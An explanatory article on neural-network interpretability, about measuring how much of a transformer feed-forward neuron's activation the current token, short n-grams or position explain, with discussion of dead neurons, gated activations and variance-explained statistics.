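# How much of a feed-forward neuron's activation the current token and short n-grams explain

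## Feed-forward neurons, tokens and n-grams

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are pieces of text such as short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. Most of the network's parameters are in its feed-forward layers, which many papers call MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. A feed-forward neuron is one entry of the hidden vector inside such a layer, a number that the layer computes at each position of the text.

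Some of these numbers track something very simple. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) describes a neuron in OPT-66b, Meta's 66-billion-parameter model, that fires almost only on "weather", with or without a capital letter or a preceding space. Other neurons fire on a particular run of two or three tokens, and some respond to position in the text, regardless of its content. A list of the tokens, n-grams or positions that activate such a neuron is enough to describe it. Measuring how many neurons such lists can describe, and how well, requires a clear definition of a neuron's input and output.

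### From token to residual stream

A tokeniser splits text into tokens before the network runs. Many tokenisers are variants of byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by merging frequent sequences of characters, but their vocabularies differ. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) lists a different variant for each of the three model families it covers, GPT-J, Llama and Pythia, so a token-by-token table made for one family does not carry over to another. Tokens also do not match words one to one. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that a common word such as "on" often has four tokens, because it can appear with or without a capital letter and with or without a preceding space. A rare word may be split into several tokens.

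The current token is the token at the position where a neuron's activation is recorded. An n-gram is the sequence of n tokens ending with the current token. If each word in "the prime minister" is one token and the current token is "minister", the unigram is "minister", the bigram is "prime minister" and the trigram is the whole phrase.

The network looks up each token in a table to get a vector, its embedding. Each position then carries a running vector, the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each block of the network has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer adds information from the streams of earlier tokens to the stream of the current one. The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time,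 so a feed-forward neuron can depend on an earlier token only through attention, in the same block or an earlier one.

### The neuron as a formula

Write h for the residual stream at one position and x for the same vector after normalisation, a rescaling that most models apply before each layer. A neuron has a vector of input weights w, a bias b and a nonlinear function f. Its activation is

a = f(w·x + b)

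The number inside the brackets is the pre-activation. It grows as x lines up with w, so w sets the pattern that the neuron matches and b sets how good the match has to be. Each neuron also has an output vector v, and the layer adds v to the stream in proportion to a. For a layer with m neurons and an output bias c, the update is

h ← h + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ + c

A feed-forward layer usually has about four times as many neurons as h has entries. For example, the model in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) had 4,096 neurons per layer and 1,024 entries in h. At that ratio, the feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters in the blocks.

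The "weather" neuron sits in layer 5 of OPT-66b. When the model processes the token "weather", the stream at that position enters the layer containing the token's embedding, a vector for the position, and whatever the earlier layers have added. Attention adds information from the preceding tokens. The model then normalises the result and takes its dot product with w. If the product is 3.0 and the bias is −2.2 (both numbers are invented), the pre-activation is 0.8, f leaves it unchanged, and the layer adds 0.8v to the stream.

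To see what that addition does, Voita and colleagues multiplied v by the matrix that converts the final stream into scores for the next token. The vector raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow "weather", and lowers the score of "weather" itself. At almost any other token, the pre-activation is negative, so f returns zero and the neuron contributes nothing.

### What counts as "off"

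That clean zero depends on the choice of f. OPT models use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so "the neuron fired" simply means that its activation is not zero. Many later models use smoother functions. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed one that weights its input by magnitude, where ReLU gates it by sign. Swish, also known as SiLU, has a similar shape. For a pre-activation z, with Φ the cumulative normal distribution and σ the logistic function:

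| Function | Formula | z = −4 | z = −1 | z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | −0.0001 | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| Swish | z·σ(z) | −0.07 | −0.27 | 0.73 |

In some neurons, the small negative values affect the model's predictions. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, set only the negative pre-activations to zero in a few neurons per layer, choosing those whose pre-activations were furthest from a bell curve. Doing this to 2% of the neurons doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In Qwen3 8B, it took 5% of the neurons to double perplexity. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons did far less damage.

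Because the experiment targeted unusual neurons, it doesn't show how much a typical neuron does when its pre-activation is negative. In one neuron of Pythia 1.4B, the similar inputs that the neuron separated most were mostly function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both pre-activations were negative but had different values. Counting only positive activations would have missed those differences.

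Gated units complicate matters further. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single dot product with two and multiplied the results. In the SwiGLU version, leaving out biases, the activation is

a = Swish(w_gate·x) · (w_in·x)

A SwiGLU layer has three weight matrices where the older layer has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. SwiGLU still predicted held-out text better than ReLU (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677). Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. SwiGLU has since become standard. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

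A gated neuron can produce a large value of either sign, and the sign alone is little evidence of which of the two factors caused it. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the word "again". At 67.7% of positions the gate was positive and the other factor negative, which makes the activation negative. Both factors were negative at 17.34% of positions, and the pattern that fits "again" appeared among these, for example on "once" in "once again". The activation there is positive but small, because Swish never falls much below −0.28. Looking only at the neuron's largest positive activations would turn up the cases where both factors were positive, in which Gerstner and Schütze saw no obvious pattern.

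Much of the detailed work on when neurons fire comes from ReLU models such as OPT, and its counts do not transfer directly to gated models. Variance is easier to compare between the two kinds of model because it can be calculated from just the activation a at each position, whatever function produced it, without deciding which values count as "off".

### Why the current token is not the whole input

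One might expect a neuron in the very first layer to depend on the current token alone, since no other layer has done anything yet. In most models this is false, because attention runs before the feed-forward layer in each block. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives the GPT-2 version:

h′ = h + attention(norm(h))

h″ = h′ + feed-forward(norm(h′))

In the first block, h contains the token's embedding and a position vector. But the feed-forward layer receives h′, which also contains information from earlier tokens, so the same token gives the layer slightly different inputs in different texts.

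*Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers* (2023) reports that attention's output is small in norm compared with the residual stream it is added to. This suggests that the current token has more influence on neurons' activations, at least in early layers. But an individual neuron can still depend mostly on attention's output, since its weight vector w can point along the direction attention writes, leaving the neuron nearly insensitive to the rest of the stream. Gurnee and colleagues found a GPT-2 neuron that fires approximately if and only if the previous token contains a comma, so its activation depends almost entirely on what attention adds.

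Some models run attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, with both starting from the same h. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes this design, adopted mainly for speed, and GPT-J and Pythia use it too. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) points out that the feed-forward output in a GPT-J block therefore depends on the previous block's output and not on attention in its own block. GPT-J also applies its position signal inside attention, so the signal never enters the residual stream, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes. Each neuron in GPT-J's first block is therefore a function of the current token only, and a table with one value per token predicts its activation perfectly. This is not guaranteed from the second block on, but the first block is a useful check on measuring code, which should return 100%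 there.

Attention often brings in the rest of a word from nearby tokens. When a word such as "cats" is split into tokens, the last of which is "ts", *From Tokens to Words* (2024) finds that the model gives the last token a vector similar to that of the whole word. The effect grows after the fourth layer and peaks in the middle of the network. Because "ts" ends many words, a neuron that responds to "cats" may look erratic in a table of single tokens but quite regular in a table of bigrams or trigrams.

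Information about the current token can persist into later layers. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the token's embedding stays there unless a layer cancels it by writing the opposite vector. A neuron in the last block can still have input weights that detect "weather". *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) recovered most tokens from their vectors at every layer of BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, though less often in deeper layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) likewise finds that word identity is easy to decode in early layers and harder in later ones. In the middle layers, its classifiers identified words with an accuracy of about 0.6 to 0.9 from the residual stream, compared with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 from attention outputs.

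The current token's signal weakens on the way to late neurons, partly because other neurons cancel it. Voita and colleagues found token detectors, neurons that fire nearly always on a few tokens and almost never on others. Over 80% of them have output vectors that point away from the tokens that trigger them. The signal is also diluted as the stream grows. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* measured the stream's norm at five layers and found that it grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. After normalisation, an embedding of fixed size therefore makes up a shrinking share of x. Late neurons can depend on the current token, but a classifier's success in finding the token does not show that they do.

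### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the transformer's creators already noted that a feed-forward layer resembles a key-value memory. Geva and colleagues turned this into a claim about trained models. They wrote the layer, without biases, as f(x·Kᵀ)·V, where each row of K is a neuron's input vector (the key) and each row of V is its output vector (the value). A neuron's activation measures how strongly x matches its key, and hence how much of its value the layer retrieves. Unlike a standard neural memory, the layer has no softmax to make the matches compete, so many keys can match at once, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. One key in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes", and one in the thirteenth responded to texts ending in a time range. In general,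 the keys of lower layers matched more superficial patterns. On this view, each value favours tokens likely to come next. Voita and colleagues argue that neurons that track position regardless of wording fit this view poorly.

A key-value memory can respond to more context than a lookup table for tokens. Its key matches the vector x, which may hold anything that attention has gathered from thousands of earlier tokens. For measurement, a lookup table has one entry per token or per n-gram and ignores everything else. Geva and colleagues could therefore be right about key-value memories, and a token table might still predict most neurons poorly.

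### What a table would have to predict

The natural measure of how well the current token, the last two or three tokens, or the position predicts a neuron's activation is the share of variance explained. To compute it, one records the activation at every position in a large body of text, then divides the variance of the neuron's mean activation per token (or n-gram, or position) by its total variance. For tokens, the share is 100% if the activation is always 2 on "weather" and 0 elsewhere, and zero if the mean activation is the same for every token, however much the activation varies with context.

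If a table reproduces a neuron's activation on new text, and so earns a high score, there is nothing more to explain about when that neuron fires. Researchers don't need to look for an abstract concept behind it and can concentrate on neurons with low scores, which are harder to explain.

However, the score measures only how well tokens predict a neuron's activation, and they can predict it even when the neuron doesn't detect tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires in medical text. Words like "patients" are more common there than elsewhere, so a token table would capture part of the neuron's behaviour even if it responded only to the general subject. The score would also change with the mix of texts.

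Inspecting examples by eye carries a different risk. Geva and colleagues had annotators look at the 25 texts that most strongly activated each key. These texts come from the extreme top of the neuron's activation range, so even if all 25 end in the same word, the neuron may activate more weakly on thousands of texts without that word, or stay inactive on most texts that contain it. Someone who labels it "the weather neuron" on this evidence and switches it off may change how the model handles unrelated text.

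Much of the existing evidence bears indirectly on how much of a neuron's activation the current token and short n-grams explain. Voita and colleagues counted neurons that pass a strict test for detecting tokens, which excludes every neuron that the current token explains only in part. Gurnee and colleagues calculated reductions in variance, but for one yes-or-no label at a time, such as whether the token contains a digit, and they concentrated on the 1–5% of neurons that recur across separately trained models.

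## Recording activations and counting neurons that never or rarely fire

The share of variance explained depends on which text is used, how its first token is handled and, in gated models, which value is recorded as the activation.

### Text and storage

Voita and colleagues ran OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on over 5 million tokens of text. The text came from Reddit comments, computer code and held-out test portions of the Pile (a large public text collection), including Wikipedia, mathematics problems and Hacker News. To look for neurons that never fire, they used over 20 million tokens, adding European Parliament proceedings, legal texts, PubMed abstracts and Stack Exchange posts. Varied text matters for this count because a neuron that responds only to legal citations would appear never to fire if tested only on Wikipedia.

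Gerstner and Schütze adopted the figure of 20 million tokens for GLUScope, their tool for examining gated neurons. They randomly sampled 45,734 texts from Dolma, a public training corpus, and truncated each to at most 1,024 tokens. The texts average about 440 tokens, so early positions are much more common in the sample than late ones. This has little effect on measurements of how tokens affect activation, but it would distort measurements of the effect of position. Voita and colleagues used only texts of the full 2,048 tokens to measure position.

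Storing every activation is rarely practical. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, count 524,288 feed-forward neurons in Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Over 20 million tokens, those neurons produce about 10 trillion values, or 21 terabytes at two bytes each. Researchers therefore keep summaries, but a badly chosen summary can make later calculations impossible. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) saved memory by averaging each neuron's absolute activation over a whole prompt, and the activation on a single token can't be recovered from that average. To calculate the share of variance that the current token explains, it is enough to keep the sum and sum of squares of each neuron's activation over all positions, plus a sum and a count for each distinct token.

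### The first token

Many models receive a special marker before the text. Voita and colleagues excluded this marker from their search for token detectors because it accounts for the majority of many neurons' activations. Gerstner and Schütze note that TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, inserts the marker by default, while the Hugging Face library does not.

A single marker per text can account for most of a neuron's variance. Suppose a neuron's activation is 40 on the marker and fluctuates around zero with a variance of 1 everywhere else (invented numbers). In a sample like GLUScope's, the marker fills about 0.23% of positions, yet it would contribute about 3.7 of a total variance of 4.7. A table of tokens or a table of positions would each explain almost 80% of this neuron's variance, even if ordinary tokens predicted nothing. It is safer to leave the marker out of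 the main calculation and report its effect separately.

### Gate, linear branch or product

A ReLU or GELU neuron has one obvious value to record, but a SwiGLU neuron has three: the gate w_gate·x, the linear branch w_in·x, and the product of the linear branch with the gate's Swish value. The product is the natural choice because it multiplies the neuron's output vector. An open gate alone is weak evidence that a neuron contributed to the output because, as *ReLU² Wins* (2024) points out, the neuron's output is zero whenever the linear branch is zero.

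However, the product can hide a dependence on tokens. For example, a neuron's gate might always be 2 on "weather", while its linear branch is +1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half. The product is then 1.76 or −1.76, with a mean of zero. A token table of the product would show no effect of "weather", even though the token fully determines the gate. Recording all three values reveals such cases.

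GLUScope sorts positions by the signs of the two factors, and for each combination it shows how often it occurs and the 16 texts with the strongest activations:

| Gate | Linear branch | Product |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, can be large |
| positive | negative | negative, can be large |
| negative | positive | negative, usually small |
| negative | negative | positive, usually small |

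In the "again" neuron from OLMo-7B, the product fell as low as −5.12 when the gate was positive and the linear branch was negative, often just before an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The pattern for "again" appeared when both factors were negative, and there the product never exceeded 1.58. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so the large negative values contribute much more to it. A table could therefore score well on this neuron while missing the part of its behaviour that is easiest to interpret.

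Large values of both signs seem to be normal in gated models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that in Gemma 3 4B, the distribution of the products of the gate and linear branch peaks sharply at zero and has heavy tails on both sides. In one neuron from layer 22, the gate was usually positive, and the linear branch was negative about as often as positive. Keeping only positive products would discard about half of such a neuron's activations.

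### Dead neurons in OPT

A dead neuron is one that never fires on a large body of text. In OPT-66b, Voita and colleagues found that more than 70% of the neurons in some layers were dead on their 20 million tokens. The dead neurons were concentrated in the first half of the network, and the second half had none. Larger models had more dead neurons. Their other neurons also fired less often than those in smaller models, and least often in the layers with the most dead neurons.

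Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mostly with shallow patterns, such as particular words. These are few enough that a large model can dedicate neurons to some of them, whereas the finer concepts in later layers far outnumber the available neurons. This would explain why early neurons fire rarely, but it is less clear whether it explains why so many never fire.

An experiment on a much smaller model is evidence against the idea that early layers simply have more neurons than they need. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer ReLU model with 32,768 neurons per layer and counted how many fired in a batch of text. In the first layer, 7,455 fired. They then trained a new model in which each layer had only as many neurons as had fired in that layer of the original. The new model performed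 substantially worse, and its first layer used only 1,364 of its 7,455 neurons. If the original's idle neurons had been surplus, the new first layer should have used nearly all of its neurons. The experiment shrank every layer with idle neurons at once, so it doesn't isolate the first layer, but it suggests that the share of silent neurons depends on how training proceeds as well as on how many patterns there are to store.

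The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, also made a large difference to how many neurons fired. In Wild and Anderson's standard setup, 13.3% of first-layer neurons fired in a batch, compared with 37.4% at a third of the learning rate.

The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead neurons, although both smaller and larger OPT models do. Voita and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation, which the 350M model applies after each attention and feed-forward block, while the others apply it before. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model. Training two models that differ only in where they apply normalisation would be a firmer test.

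### How much text is enough?

A neuron that fires on average once per 50 million tokens isn't dead, but it will often look dead. If its firings are independent of one another, the chance of seeing at least one in 20 million tokens is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000,000)^20,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 33%

So two out of three such neurons would count as dead in a sample the size of Voita and colleagues'. With 5 million tokens, the chance of seeing one fire falls to about 10%. If a neuron doesn't fire in 20 million tokens, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is less than about once per 6.7 million tokens.

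Firings aren't independent, which makes a rarely firing neuron even easier to miss. A neuron that responds to a rare subject may fire ten times in one document and then not again for hundreds of millions of tokens. If the neuron above fires in bursts of ten, bursts occur about once per 500 million tokens, and a sample of 20 million tokens has about a 4% chance of including one.

Wild and Anderson's counts show how differently layers respond to more text. The figures are the percentage of each layer's neurons that fired at least once:

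| Layer | One token | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 58.8 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 54.2 | 73.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 50.7 | 86.1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 58.0 | 95.6 |

In the last layer, only 3% of neurons fire on a typical token, but nearly all of them fire somewhere in the batch. In the first layer, almost no additional neurons fire when the sample has 16 times as much text, so most of the silent ones would probably stay silent in a much larger sample. Plotting the number of silent neurons against the number of tokens shows whether the count has levelled off.

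Published counts of dead neurons use very different cut-offs, so a percentage means little without the number of tokens used to measure it. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) calls a neuron dead if it does not fire during one training step, which is just over a million tokens, and reports more than 30% dead at its recommended setting. Those models were trained with a penalty on activations, which pushes neurons to fire less. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens, because measuring over a single batch often marks rare features as dead.

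### Trying to wake silent units

One way to test whether a silent unit is really dead is to write text designed to activate it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried this on 1,850 apparently dead features in Gemma-2 2B. They tested features from sparse autoencoders rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal vectors as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once.

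Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate supposedly dead features with prompts built from the tokens whose scores each feature raises or lowers most. For each feature, they used 150 sentences written by another language model and 1,450 random combinations of the tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the supposedly dead features from the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those from the feed-forward layers. In 73% of the successful cases, a beginning-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough.

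The low figure for feed-forward layers is more relevant here, but it doesn't show that the other 91% can never activate. The method assumes that a feature responds to tokens related to the ones it affects, which may not hold for a feature that detects, say, a formatting pattern. Many of the successes may also depend on a token appearing first in a text, a position where most tokens never appear in an ordinary sample.

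Searching for prompts that activate a neuron could also be tried on OPT's silent neurons. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) searches for readable prompts that maximise a chosen neuron's activation, and demonstrates this on six feed-forward neurons in Pythia-12B, but not on dead ones. For a dead ReLU neuron, the search would have to maximise the pre-activation, because the activation stays at zero however close a prompt comes to triggering it.

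Neurons in GPT-J's first block depend only on the current token, so running every token in the vocabulary once would show which of them ever have a positive pre-activation.

### Do newer models have dead neurons?

Some recent models still use activation functions that produce exact zeros. Nemotron-H 8B uses squared ReLU, and *BitSparse* (2026) found that 92.7% of its feed-forward activations were zero. This sparsity figure alone doesn't show how many neurons are dead, because it would be the same if every neuron fired on 7.3% of tokens or if 7.3% of neurons fired on every token and the rest never did. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reported that larger transformers have a smaller percentage of nonzero activations, which could also be true with every neuron in use.

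With GELU and Swish, a neuron almost never outputs exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold for counting it as firing, and their choice can change the result considerably. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) compared how often one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small fired depending on how many of seven others in that layer were firing. Its firing rate varied by 96.4 percentage points with a threshold of 0.01 but by 23.0 points with a threshold of 1.0, because fewer activations counted as firing.

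The OPT pattern also appears in at least one GELU model. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found more dead neurons in the first layers of both OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, a Microsoft model that uses GELU. Counts were consistently low in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, which the paper tentatively attributes to Swish. But the low counts could also come from the threshold used to define a dead neuron. If the output's absolute value must exceed 0.01, a neuron with a pre-activation of −4 counts as silent under GELU but active under Swish, even though it is equally far from matching its input pattern in both cases.

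Dewulf and colleagues provide the most detailed counts for newer models. They found that Muon, a training algorithm that has become popular for large language models, can keep some neurons from learning much. A neuron with small gradients receives small updates, so it changes little and its gradients stay small. In models that others had already trained, they called a neuron dead if it would receive very little of each update and its typical activation was less than 5% of the median for its layer.

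By this test, about 5,630 of Rnj-1's 524,288 neurons were dead, or 1.1%. They were concentrated in the early layers, and the dead share stayed below 0.1% beyond layer ten. In Laguna-XS.2, whose first layer is the only one with an ordinary feed-forward block, about 28.5% of that layer's 8,192 neurons were dead. The test used several kinds of text, including web pages, code and mathematics, and over 99% of the dead neurons in each model were dead on all of them. It is therefore unlikely that these neurons seemed dead only because the sample lacked a subject that would activate them. Dewulf and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because they could not observe the original training.

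In some newer models, dead neurons are also concentrated in early layers, but they have not been shown to occur on the scale seen in OPT-66b. The cause may differ too, since Muon's starvation of neurons results from how the weights are updated rather than from how many shallow patterns a layer has to represent.

### What silent neurons do to an average

The share of variance explained is undefined for a ReLU neuron that never fires, because its total variance is zero and the calculation becomes 0/0. Software may return an error, a blank or a zero, and the way we count these dead neurons can greatly change a layer's average. If 70% of a layer's neurons are dead and tokens explain an average of 60% of the variance in the rest, the layer's average is 60% with the dead neurons left out, 18% if they count as zero, and 88% if they count as perfectly predictable. Dead neurons are concentrated in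 early layers, so counting them as zero could make early layers look less dependent on tokens than late ones when the opposite is true.

A milder version of this occurred in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which scored how well various explanations predicted each neuron's activations in vision transformers. Leaving out the dead neurons, which made up about 5 to 7% of the layer in the affected models, raised most average scores by around 5%.

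With smooth activation functions, the explained share is defined but misleading for neurons that barely vary. A GELU neuron that stays around −0.0001 has a tiny but positive variance, so the share can be computed. It may even be high, although the fluctuations are too small to matter to the model. A minimum variance, set relative to the rest of the layer, excludes such neurons.

Neurons that fire very rarely cause a different problem. If a ReLU neuron fires once in the sample, the share that a token table explains is almost exactly 1/k, where k is the number of times the token it fires on occurs. The share is 100% for a token that occurs once and 0.1% for one that occurs 1,000 times, and we learn little about the neuron from either number. The problem is worse for trigram tables, because many trigrams occur only once even in a large sample. If the neuron fires on one of these, a table built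 and tested on the same text will appear to predict the neuron perfectly.

A reasonable precaution is to require a minimum number of firings, perhaps 100 spread over different documents, and to report how many neurons in each layer do not meet it. In parts of OPT-66b, most neurons would not meet this minimum, and an average for those layers would describe only the minority that fire.

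## Calculating the share of variance explained

The calculation excludes silent and nearly silent neurons. For each remaining neuron, it splits the variance of the activation into variance between different tokens and variance between occurrences of the same token.

### The formula

Let a be the activation at one position and g the group that the position belongs to. Positions can be grouped by token, bigram, trigram or place in the text. Let μ be the neuron's overall mean activation and m(g) its mean within group g. At every position,

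a − μ = (a − m(g)) + (m(g) − μ)

Now square both sides and average over all positions. The cross term vanishes, because the deviations from a group's own mean add up to zero within that group. This leaves the law of total variance:

Var(a) = E[Var(a | g)] + Var(E[a | g])

The first term on the right is the average variance within groups, and the second is the variance of the group means. The share of variance explained is the second term divided by the total:

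S(g) = Var(E[a | g]) / Var(a)

Statisticians call this ratio eta squared. It is also the R² of a regression with one indicator variable per group.

*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) calculated the share of variance explained for neurons in an English-to-Spanish translation model. The model was an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that transformers replaced. In one neuron, the current token explained 94% of the variance in activation and the position in the sentence explained 0.71%. In another, the token explained 10% and the position 92%. Both neurons ranked among the top ten on a measure of importance, so they may not be typical.

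*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) uses the same law and reports that individual tokens explain about 1 to 10% of the variance in the layer number at which a sparse autoencoder's feature is active. Besides measuring a different variance, this ratio differs from S(g) because its numerator is the within-token variance, which S(g) counts as unexplained.

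S(g) follows from the sums and counts stored during recording. If group g occurs n_g times and its activations add up to T_g, and if T and Q are the sums of all N activations and of their squares, then

S(g) = (Σ T_g²/n_g − T²/N) / (Q − T²/N)

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a layer of 16,384 neurons, storing the token sums takes about 3.3 gigabytes at four bytes per sum. There can be many millions of bigrams, so computing their sums usually requires processing the neurons in batches.

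### A worked example

Suppose a text contains only four tokens, with these invented values for one neuron:

| Token | Frequency | Mean activation | Standard deviation | Variance between tokens | Variance within tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0162 | 0.0050 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0097 | 0.0030 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.0135 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 1 | 0.3976 | 0.0500 |
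| All | 1.00 | 0.18 | | 0.4236 | 0.0715 |

Each entry in the "between" column is the token's frequency times the squared distance of its mean from 0.18. Each entry in the "within" column is the frequency times the squared standard deviation. The total variance is 0.4236 + 0.0715 = 0.4951, and the share explained is 0.4236 / 0.4951, or about 0.86.

Token D appears at only 5% of positions but accounts for 94% of the variance between tokens and 70% of the variance within them. The share of variance explained therefore depends mostly on how well the table predicts the neuron's activation when it is strongly active.

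A bigram table could explain some of the remaining 14% of the variance. Suppose D has a mean activation of 3.8 after one word and 2.2 after another, and the two cases are equally common. Splitting D by the previous word moves 0.032 from the "within" column to the "between" column, which raises the share explained to 0.92.

### Why no other predictor based on tokens can do better

A researcher might suspect that a table of averages is too crude and that a cleverer model could predict more from the same token. It can't. For any prediction p(g) that depends only on the group,

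E[(a − p(g))²] = E[Var(a | g)] + E[(m(g) − p(g))²]

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the prediction. The second reaches its minimum of zero when p(g) equals the group mean, so even a large neural network that received only the current token could at best match the table of group means.

The share of variance explained can't fall as the n-gram gets longer. Every bigram contains the current token, so the best prediction from the bigram is at least as accurate as the best prediction from the current token alone. The comparison has to use the same positions for every n-gram length. The first token of a text has no bigram and the first two have no trigram, so it is simplest to drop the opening positions from all the calculations.

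The full text up to and including the current token explains 100% of the variance, because a trained transformer is deterministic and the same text always produces the same activation, apart from tiny rounding differences. This follows from how the network works. A table could not demonstrate it, because almost every long text occurs only once.

The variance that the current token leaves unexplained comes from the earlier text, including its length. If the current token explains 30% of an artificial neuron's variance, the other 70% depends on the earlier text, even if nobody can describe how. In recordings from animals, some of the unexplained variance may be noise, because a biological neuron responds differently when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus.

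### Rare n-grams appear to explain themselves

These guarantees apply to the true means. A mean estimated from a sample includes some of the chance variation in the activations it averages. If an n-gram occurs only once, its estimated mean includes all of that variation, because the mean is the single activation.

With K groups and N positions, labels that have nothing to do with the neuron score on average

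(K − 1) / (N − 1)

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, illustrates this with a simulation by David Freedman. In 1,000 runs of a regression with 100 observations and 50 coefficients, R² centred on 0.5, although none of the variables was related to the outcome.

If 100,000 tokens of text contain 20,000 distinct bigrams, a bigram table will score about 0.20 on a neuron that bigrams don't affect. If the same text has 60,000 distinct trigrams, the trigram table will score about 0.60. A graph of these scores would make the neuron seem to respond to longer phrases.

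Averaging over many neurons doesn't remove the error. If activations are normally distributed, the textbook's formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.002 in the bigram case, so almost every unrelated neuron would score close to 0.20. The error is much smaller for single tokens in a large sample. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 million positions, it adds only about 0.25 percentage points.

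*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* says the difference between the raw share and a corrected one is typically small. That is reasonable for experiments that compare a handful of groups, but n-gram tables can have one group for every few observations.

The problem is worse in real text than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that unrelated labels fall at random across the text, but rare n-grams cluster in particular documents. For example, a surname may occur five times, all in one article about football. A neuron that responds to football will be active all five times, and the table will show its activation as explained by the surname.

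### Held-out text, corrections and shuffled labels

The most direct remedy is to build the table from one set of documents and test it on another. The score on the new text is

1 − Σ(a − predicted a)² / Σ(a − mean a)²

The data should be split by document. If some of the surname's five occurrences were used to build the table and the others to test it, the share of variance explained would still be inflated, because the surname identifies the article.

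A held-out score can be negative, because predictions from poorly estimated means can be worse than using the overall mean everywhere. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, examines this for regressions where each observation is predicted from a fit to all the others. An observation's held-out error equals its ordinary error divided by 1 − h, where h measures the observation's influence on its own prediction. In a table of means, h is 1/n for an n-gram that occurs n times. Leaving out one occurrence therefore increases the error by a quarter for an n-gram that occurs five times and doubles it for one that occurs twice. If the n-gram occurs only once, the table has no data left to predict it from.

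Suppose a neuron's activation is unrelated to the bigram, and 20,000 bigrams occur five times each. The true share is zero, but the raw score would be +0.20, and Tipton's formula gives an expected score of about −0.25. Uneven group sizes increase the penalty, and n-gram frequencies are extremely uneven. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found in *Tokenized SAEs* that many n-grams in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, were over a million times as common as an arbitrary n-gram.

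Another option is to correct the raw share. Adjusted R² does this with

1 − (1 − S) · (N − 1) / (N − K)

In the bigram example, the correction reduces a raw score of 0.20 to zero. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* equates the corrected share with epsilon squared. Neuroscientists often use a close relative, omega squared. For instance, *Gamma and beta bursts during working memory readout* uses it to measure how much of a neuron's firing depends on the stimulus, because in small samples the raw share is above zero on average even when the stimulus has no effect.

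These corrections work best when the variance is similar in every group, unlike in the worked example, where D's standard deviation is ten times A's. If rare n-grams have larger variances than common ones, adjusted R² removes too little. Calculating the correction separately for each n-gram avoids this, but it requires storing a sum of squares for each one and still doesn't work for n-grams that occur only once.

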